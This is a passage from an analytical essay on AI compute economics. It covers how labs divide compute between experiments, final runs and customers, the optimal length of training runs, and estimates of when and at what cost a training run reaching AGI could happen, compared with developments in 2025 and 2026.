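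That is far less than the optimum from the formula for output, even when the formula includes research. Suppose experiments improve algorithms, and 1% more research eventually makes those algorithms r% better. Then the best division between serving customers, experiments and final runs is 1 : c × r : c. The table uses c = 1 and Davidson's r of 1.25 for software.

| | Final runs | Experiments and other research | Serving customers |
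|---|---|---|---|
| Formula without research | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Formula with research | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 7% | 66% | 26% |

To match OpenAI's ratio of experiments to final runs, r would have to be about 9, which is hard to believe. A more likely explanation for the high ratio is that the formula treats the benefits of research and training as lasting equally long. A better algorithm improves every later model, while a final run produces a model that a newer one may replace within months. A company that expects to be several times larger next year also has good reason to work on next year's methods now.

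Companies that follow the leaders might be able to skip some of the experiments, but Denain and Wu's figures give this only mixed support. MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in a year, put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. But Z.ai, which spent $216 million, put in a share close to OpenAI's, and so did MiniMax if its video models are excluded.

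In 2025 OpenAI's compute spending rose to about $16 billion. Epoch AI thinks roughly half went to research, but OpenAI's accounts suggest a somewhat larger share. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, though some of that may have paid for other things. The cost of revenue, which is probably largely inference, was $7.5 billion. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts the 2024 cost of revenue at $2.65 billion.

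Revenue more than tripled over the same period, but the largest training run did not grow with it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stages of training, and that competition made it unwilling to wait. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to return to a larger run. Meanwhile, serving customers kept getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December, OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for GPT-5 and the models offered alongside it, ten times the central estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run.

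Reinforcement learning makes these comparisons harder. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took 1–30% as many FLOP as training the underlying model. But each of those FLOP costs more, because the model spends much of the time generating answers to learn from, which leaves the chips partly idle. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in ordinary training, while for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. A FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore costs roughly two to seven times as much as a FLOP of ordinary training. At the top of Epoch AI's range, with 30% as many FLOP, reinforcement learning would have cost 70–220% as much as the original training.

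For 2026, total spending on compute is much clearer than how that compute was divided among uses. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, when its revenue was $33.2 billion, but according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, this figure covers more than serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to measure three things for the public, including the allocation of compute, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor its numbers.

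### When to start

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it buys chips and starts training now, the run can last a long time. If it waits, the same money buys better chips, but the run has to be shorter.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, find the best compromise. Let the run start L years before the deadline, and let the performance that a dollar buys grow at a continuously compounded rate g. Chips bought at the start are then e^(−gL) times as good as those on sale at the deadline, so

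total compute = constant × L × e^(−gL)

The derivative with respect to L is proportional to (1 − gL), which is zero when

L = 1/g

For a run of L years, a short delay shortens the run by a fraction 1/L per year of waiting and improves the developer's chips at the rate g. When the run is longer than 1/g years, the improvement outweighs the lost time, and the developer should wait. The estimate available in 2022 was that performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which gives a g of 0.281 and a best length of 3.55 years.

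Better algorithms are another reason to wait, at least if the developer must choose its methods at the start. Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541. Adding the two rates gives 0.822, which shortens the best run length to 1.22 years, or just under 15 months.

Budgets were growing even faster, at a rate of 1.03. A developer that waits for a bigger budget as well as better chips and algorithms should train for only 6.5 months. The article originally gave 2.5 months for this case because of a mistake in the growth rates. Its conclusion still has the old number, but the table beside it has been corrected.

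But a developer can start with the chips it can afford and add more as funds arrive, so rising budgets give it no reason to delay. If algorithms don't improve over time, the best length is again 3.55 years. Sevilla and colleagues added a case in May 2026 in which algorithms do improve, and the developer can add chips during the run but can't switch to better algorithms. The best length is then 10.2 months.

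The table repeats these calculations using current growth rates instead of those from the start of this decade's boom: 1.49-fold a year for chips, 3.5-fold for budgets and tenfold for algorithms. The ranges cover rates of algorithmic improvement from fiftyfold to twofold a year.

| What improves | Longest run, 2022 rates | Longest run, 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 7.3 months |
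| Chips and algorithms | 14.6 months | 4.4 months (2.8–11) |
| All three | 6.5 months | 3.0 months (2.2–5.1) |
| All three, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 3.7 months (2.5–7.9) |

Algorithmic progress now matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it is also the rate that researchers know least about.

### The nine-month limit

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. It then updated its limit on run length for the case where chips and algorithms both improve. Assuming yearly progress of threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, it estimated a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

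If training times keep growing at the same pace, they will reach that limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The uncertainty is wider still with the 2026 rates. Tenfold algorithmic progress gives a limit of 4.4 months, which the trend would have crossed around mid-2025, while twofold progress gives a limit of 11 months, which the trend would not reach until early 2028.

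The limit is a soft one. With Epoch AI's rates, and for the same deadline, a run can be much shorter or longer than the optimum without losing much effective compute:

| Length of the run | Effective compute, compared with an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

So it matters little to a developer whether the best length for a run is seven months or ten, but a two-year run would deliver less than half of what the same money could have bought.

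Longer runs have been a cheap way to scale up because they use the same chips for more months. Epoch AI credits them with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. At current rates, the share is closer to a fifth. If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, the compute in the largest run would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either in larger clusters or across several sites.

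Longer runs would add little compute. Extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months multiplies the compute by 2.9, less than half an order of magnitude, while Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 4 orders of magnitude.

### Do developers plan this way?

Developers don't seem to have solved this problem in past runs. Among 95 runs up to 2023 with enough data for a test, the average run used a type of chip that had been on the market for two and a half years, so the developer got about half the performance per dollar it could have had. Runs on better chips were not consistently shorter than other runs in the same year, although they should have been if developers were trading time for quality. Some researchers who train open models say they can't predict progress well enough to plan around it.

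New chips also come out only every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same chips.

None of this disproves the limit. The longest of the 95 runs took six months, which is within every limit in the 2022 column above. But many other theories also predict runs of less than a year. Sevilla and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether developers do the calculation, because many laboratories start runs at different times, and the largest new model in any given quarter will come from the one that happened to start closest to the best date. This is a reasonable defence of the result as a limit on record-breaking runs if laboratories have similar budgets. A laboratory that can spend three times as much as its rivals can hold the record even with a badly timed run.

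The calculation counts the whole purchase price of the chips towards a single run, as if the developer threw them away at the deadline. That assumption is harder to defend, because real developers go on using their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A developer that can rent any number of chips by the hour should wait until just before the deadline and train very quickly on an enormous cluster. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply to small rented runs. They focused mainly on the largest runs and didn't study renting in much depth. When they wrote, some of the companies that usually trained the largest models, such as Google and Meta, bought their own chips.

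Extra chips are also a poor substitute for time. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), eight times as many chips shortened the training of a small language model only 2.7-fold, so the faster run used about three times as many chip-hours for the same result. In another comparison, 64 chips produced the best model under a short deadline, but 16 chips with four times as long and a different setup produced a better one. These models were about a thousand times smaller than the largest ones, so the exact ratios may not carry over. Still, the results show why a developer wouldn't squeeze a whole run into a few days even if it could rent the chips.

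Developers have several practical reasons to keep runs shorter. Chips fail, and developers sometimes have to discard part of the work after finding a bug. When Meta trained a large language model called OPT on about a thousand chips, it could not keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time. A long run also ties up money while the market changes. A developer with a good model ready to sell may lose more by delaying its release another month than it gains from the extra training, as OpenAI seems to have decided with GPT-5.

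### Training that never stops

GATE avoids the question of length by treating all training as one run that never ends. *GATE* justifies this partly on the grounds that developers now train a base model, then add reinforcement learning and specialised training, and can release intermediate versions while training continues.

If a developer could apply every new algorithm to its existing model, better algorithms would give it no reason to wait. Only the timing of chip purchases would then limit the length of a run, to two and a half years at current rates. But some improvements, such as a new network design, require training a new model from scratch. If algorithms improve tenfold in a year and none of the new methods work on the old model, a new model can catch up using a ninth as many FLOP as the old run has already used, even if the developer uses the same number of additional FLOP to keep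 training the old one. If algorithms improve only twofold, the new model needs as many FLOP as the old run has used so far.

Reality lies between these extremes. OpenAI built its first reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning to models it already had, so at least some large improvements don't require starting over. The growth rate in the formula should therefore include only improvements that require a new model. If half of the tenfold yearly algorithmic improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, can be added to an existing model, the limit for chips and algorithms rises from 4.4 months to 7.7. A developer then has to decide how long to keep building on one base model before training another.

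GATE treats all training so far as a single never-ending run. While growth is fast, this shortcut has little effect on estimates of the largest run. If the effective compute used for training grows 52-fold a year, the last 8.6 months account for 94% of all training so far, so including the older 6% makes little difference. But if spending levelled off, so that each year compute grew 1.5-fold and algorithms improved twofold, the last 8.6 months would account for only 54%. GATE's run would then be nearly twice as large as any run a developer could complete in 8.6 months.

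## What would the run that reaches AGI cost, and when?

If training AGI takes as much effective compute as Davidson guessed in 2023, a developer could train it in 2032 on a cluster costing about $730 billion. If a 2025 re-estimate of his model is right, a $140 billion cluster would be enough in 2029. Both figures assume that each year algorithms improve threefold and the budget for the largest cluster grows 1.7-fold, about as fast as the big cloud companies' capital spending.

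Better chips and algorithms cut the cost of the same training run by a factor of about 4.5 every year, so a developer that waits two years pays about a twentieth as much. The date of the run that reaches AGI therefore depends more on how much compute AGI requires than on how much anyone will spend, and the evidence on how much compute it requires is poor.

### Where the requirements come from

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, meaning that experts in 2020 could have done it with that much computation if they'd had two to five years to experiment with it. He started from Cotra's biological estimates for transformative AI and multiplied them by ten, because AGI is a harder target. He also lowered the chance that AGI would take more computation than all of evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

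Those estimates begin with the human brain. Cotra counted about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing once a second and performing one FLOP each time, then multiplied by ten as a margin to get 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, call this far too low. They cite an experiment that needed about a thousand artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron, and point out that a neuron computes when it stays silent as well as when it fires. They estimate 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second.

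They turn this into a training requirement in two ways. Thirty years of learning at that speed comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Scaling up a chipmaker's estimate for a brain-sized language model gives 8 × 10³⁴, which they find more believable. The two estimates differ by almost five orders of magnitude. Both assume that someone invents algorithms that learn as humans do, so they can't be compared directly with a figure for 2020 algorithms.

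Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%, but they define it as AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The biggest single obstacle in their calculation is the cost of running such AI. They don't think training takes more computation than Davidson estimates.

The 2025 re-estimate starts from existing AI instead of the brain. It assumes that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and took about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train, measured with 2022 algorithms. Davidson's central guesses are that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% takes 2 orders of magnitude more training compute, and that going from 20% to 100% takes another 4. Starting at 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

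The 2.5% figure is a judgement that draws on METR's tests, in which late-2024 models did about as well as researchers who had four hours for the same problem. The re-estimate gives a plausible range of 1% to 10%. It also keeps Davidson's effective FLOP gap, for which the evidence has not improved.

The re-estimate's requirement is 5,000 times smaller than Davidson's, partly because it assumes 2022 algorithms rather than 2020 ones. If algorithms improved threefold a year, those of 2022 were nine times as efficient as those of 2020, and the re-estimate's figure is equivalent to 1.8 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 550 times smaller than Davidson's.

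In Davidson's model, raising the training requirement a thousandfold and widening the gap as well delays AGI by only six years. AGI arrives in 2038 if the requirement is 10³³ FLOP, in 2044 if it is 10³⁶, and in 2050 if it is 10³⁹.

Davidson thinks that letting a weaker model work longer on each problem could make the training run needed for AGI 1 to 3 orders of magnitude smaller. The world would have plenty of computation for this, because under his best-guess settings it could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone had trained one.

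### From FLOP to dollars

A dollar's worth of AI chips can perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP in a year at full speed. That is GATE's starting value, and it is almost the same for Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for $35.8 billion. A $1 trillion cluster would therefore perform about 10³⁰ FLOP in a year, and better algorithms would have to supply the rest.

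| | Davidson | 2025 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP required | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |
| Base year for algorithms | 2020 | 2022 |
| FLOP from a $1 trillion cluster in a year | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Improvement needed from algorithms | 1,000,000-fold | 200-fold |
| Time needed at threefold a year | 12.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Date | mid-2032 | late 2026 |

By this calculation, a trillion-dollar cluster would already be enough to train AGI under the re-estimate. Nobody has such a cluster, though, and the calculation leaves out two large losses. Chips reach perhaps 30% of their top speed in training, and Epoch AI estimates that a run shouldn't last much longer than 8.6 months. Together, these limits reduce the 10³⁰ FLOP to about a fifth of that amount. Algorithmic progress would take another year and a half to make up the difference.

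Chip performance per dollar is also improving by about 49% a year. The next table shows what a large enough cluster would cost in August of each year, accounting for both the losses and the better chips.

| | 2 × 10³² FLOP (2022 algorithms) | 10³⁶ FLOP (2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $6.4 trillion | $3,600 trillion |
| 2028 | $320 billion | $180 trillion |
| 2030 | $16 billion | $8.9 trillion |
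| 2032 | $0.8 billion | $450 billion |
| 2034 | $0.04 billion | $22 billion |

The lowest prices seem implausible because they require algorithms to keep improving at the same rate for twelve years. The table still shows why a forecast of AGI for a given year can imply almost any price.

### How much faster spending would help

The date also depends on what developers can afford. Suppose one of them could use a cluster like Colossus 2, which costs about $36 billion, for a single run in August 2026. The table shows when the budget for such a cluster would cover the falling price of the run that reaches AGI.

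| Yearly growth in the budget | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | early 2030, for $36 billion | spring 2034, for $36 billion |
| 1.7-fold | early 2029, for $140 billion | spring 2032, for $730 billion |
| 3.5-fold, up to $1 trillion | mid-2028, for $380 billion | early 2032, for $1 trillion |

Compared with a flat budget, the fastest budget growth brings the date forward by about a year and a half with the lower requirement and a little over two years with the higher one. Most of the benefit comes from the first increase in growth above a flat budget. With the higher requirement, a budget growing 3.5-fold a year reaches $1 trillion in 2029, and the developer then has to wait almost three years for chips and algorithms to improve enough to meet the requirement.

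The pace of algorithmic progress matters more. With budgets growing 1.7-fold, tenfold yearly progress from August 2026 would bring the dates forward to early 2028 and early 2030, while twofold progress would push them back to autumn 2029 and autumn 2033. If algorithmic progress itself depends on bigger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a flat budget would delay the dates by more than the table shows.

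These are purchase prices. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, using the $140 billion cluster for 8.6 months would cost about $30 billion plus electricity. The developer also has to pay for compute to run experiments and serve customers. If final training runs stayed at 7% of compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, a developer with a $30 billion run would spend more than $400 billion a year on compute.

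### The re-estimate's forecast

The re-estimate moved the date of full automation from 2040 to about 2030. In the online version of Davidson's model, effective compute had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. By early 2025, Epoch AI's data showed physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, for a combined growth of about twelvefold a year.

To fit this into the model, the re-estimate makes the strong assumption that research effort grows 2.4-fold a year. Software progress is then threefold a year, because Davidson's figure is 1.25 doublings of software per doubling of research, and 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The supply of good researchers can't grow that fast for long.

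| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement, 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is later than the last row because it is an average over three scenarios:

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that late-2024 AI could do | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
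| Orders of magnitude from 1% of tasks to all | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | continues | slows somewhat | slows sharply |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035 |

In the central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold a year by 2030, because budgets would otherwise approach $1 trillion. The scenarios come from a spreadsheet and leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation.

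The simulation includes that help, and with the new inputs, the simulated effective compute of the largest models jumps by about 10 orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029. Part of this jump may be an artefact, because the simulation seems to recalculate the largest run continuously, as if training took no time. A real laboratory would have to wait months for each new system.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

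The central scenario's predictions for 2025 were largely accurate. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled, in line with the three- to tenfold growth predicted for the leading AI companies. The first useful agents appeared, as predicted. Another prediction was that Anthropic would probably reach the third level of its safety scale, which is for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic introduced the safeguards for that level in May 2025, as a precaution.

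In the scenario, by the end of 2026 AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks, investment has surged, and employers have made mass layoffs that they attribute to AI. Investment has in fact surged, and the five largest builders expect to spend about $800 billion this year. The evidence on jobs is weaker. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find job losses across the economy.

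The 20% is harder to check. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doesn't settle it, because people choose tasks they think agents can do.

As a yardstick, the re-estimate reasons that if AI could do 1% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 a year, the researcher should be willing to pay about $500 a month for it. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $600 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to 30% of a $500,000 salary over 250 working days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that daily use had reached $2,400 by October, or 120% of that salary. Since AI can't be doing 120% of the work, the yardstick is no longer useful. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and its researchers give agents work that nobody would have hired a person to do.

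In the aggressive scenario, AI automates everything by the end of 2026. That has not happened, but one of the scenario's early signs, AI doing most of the research behind new results in mathematics, has appeared. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

The conservative scenario already looks too slow. In it, hardware adds only 3 orders of magnitude to the compute of the largest run between GPT-4 and 2035. A run on the whole of Colossus 2, at 30% of top speed for 8.6 months, would use about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 360 times as much as GPT-4. That is more than 2.5 of those 3 orders of magnitude.

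The central scenario underestimated prices. In it, developers train the best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, but Colossus 2 cost more than three times that a year earlier. The re-estimate's author has since agreed that the data centres would probably cost more.

The scenario's harder test comes in 2027, when AI is supposed to beat people at almost every cognitive task that takes less than a week. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) that, on its new, harder tasks, public models succeed half the time at lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, it will pass a forty-hour week early in 2027. But the scenario sets a much higher bar than succeeding half the time on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

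### Would anyone pay a trillion dollars?

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted trillion-dollar clusters around 2030. Korinek wrote the same year that trillion-dollar training runs were possible by the end of the decade if trends continued, because leading companies had been tripling their spending on training compute every year. A run uses up only about a fifth of its cluster's value. If that is counted as the run's cost, a $1 trillion run would need a cluster worth about $5 trillion, or about five times what Aschenbrenner predicted.

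The record for a single run is far below that. The highest figure in Epoch AI's table of training costs is still $500 million, for Grok 4 in July 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to chart the record up to July 2026, when it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If the record had grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have passed $1.7 billion by then. The chart covers only models with published estimates, so a more expensive run may already exist. Even if costs tripled every year from Grok 4, they would not reach $1 trillion until 2032.

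Clusters are much closer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has three scenarios for the hardware behind the largest run in 2030:

- $30 billion, if AI disappoints and companies only finish what they were already building
- $200 billion, if past trends continue
- $1 trillion, if investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent and developers manage to build faster than expected

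Computing equipment usually accounts for two-thirds of a site's price. At that share, the equipment at Colossus 2, the largest site, would have cost about $24 billion. That nearly matches the low scenario four years early, although several companies share the site. If that figure grew 1.7-fold a year, it would reach $200 billion in August 2030. It would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach $1 trillion by then.

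A trillion-dollar cluster bought in 2030 could do a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, and physical supply might allow a run that large. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that chip production would allow a run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then, and that the available data would allow 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

In 2023 the sceptics Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for AGI while it was still a speculative venture. The $100 billion figure is now out of date, since Anthropic alone has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on compute. But that money pays for many years of capacity, most of which can serve customers if the research falls short, and nobody has yet raised $100 billion for a single training run.

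Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a more careful objection. He had warned that on past trends, the hardware for one model could cost more than American GDP by the mid-2030s. He told Fortune (2024) that before anyone spends 1% of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". One per cent of American GDP is now about $300 billion, roughly what the re-estimate implies a run reaching AGI would cost in 2028. By then, investors would have seen AI come within about an order of magnitude of the requirement, so Heim's condition might be met.

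Earlier forecasts of extremely expensive training runs were wrong because developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* estimated that training a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would cost about $300 million. A model with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion, because it would also need far more data. These estimates were for designs that use every parameter for every word, but developers turned to designs that use only some of them.

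*Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* estimated that GPT-6 would probably cost $75 billion or more, and predicted that nobody would pay that much if GPT-5 was only a modest improvement. GPT-6 came out in 2026. Its training run must have cost far less than $75 billion, because OpenAI's compute spending for all purposes comes to only about $66 billion for 2025 and 2026 together. The forecast assumed that each new version would need a far larger run, but GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

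A trillion-dollar run is therefore possible in the early 2030s but may never be necessary. If the re-estimate's requirement for AGI is right, a developer could train AGI for much less before anyone had built a cluster large enough for a trillion-dollar run. If Davidson's is right, a developer that could afford $1 trillion in early 2032 could wait two years and pay $50 billion instead. Paying the larger sum would be worthwhile only if the developer feared that a rival would reach AGI first.

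### Has the price already fallen?

The sevenfold speedup that Cotra and Denain found in the decline of OpenAI's pretraining loss (log-perplexity) might mean that it has. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which published the data, says that AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

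A simple conversion of this speedup into effective compute gives an absurd answer. If the earlier decline of 0.022 a year came from effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the recent decline of 0.156 a year would mean growth of more than 7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, AI would have gone from its late-2024 level to the re-estimate's AGI in about eight months, which has not happened.

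Earlier progress in pretraining was probably unusually slow, which fits gw's explanation that OpenAI fixed an old problem and caught up. If gw is right, part of the gain won't repeat, and part came from larger runs. Only better algorithms make AGI cheaper, and we can't tell from loss figures alone how much of the gain came from them rather than from larger runs.

If algorithms are now improving tenfold a year, the run that reaches AGI would cost much less. With budgets growing 1.7-fold a year, Davidson's estimate falls from $730 billion in 2032 to about $240 billion in 2030, and the re-estimate falls from $140 billion to about $85 billion.

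The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects even faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

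This forecast implies a fairly cheap run. By the end of 2027, the budget for the largest cluster would be about $75 billion if it grew 1.7-fold a year and $210 billion if it grew 3.5-fold. With threefold algorithmic progress, clusters at those prices would supply only a tenth to a quarter of the compute the re-estimate requires. With tenfold progress and the larger budget, a developer would reach that requirement just before the end of 2027. For AGI to arrive by then, either algorithms must be improving about that fast or AGI must take even less compute than the re-estimate suggests.

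The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. OpenAI's own figures aren't enough to show whether that is right. If it is, algorithms could improve faster than the threefold rate used to calculate most of these prices.
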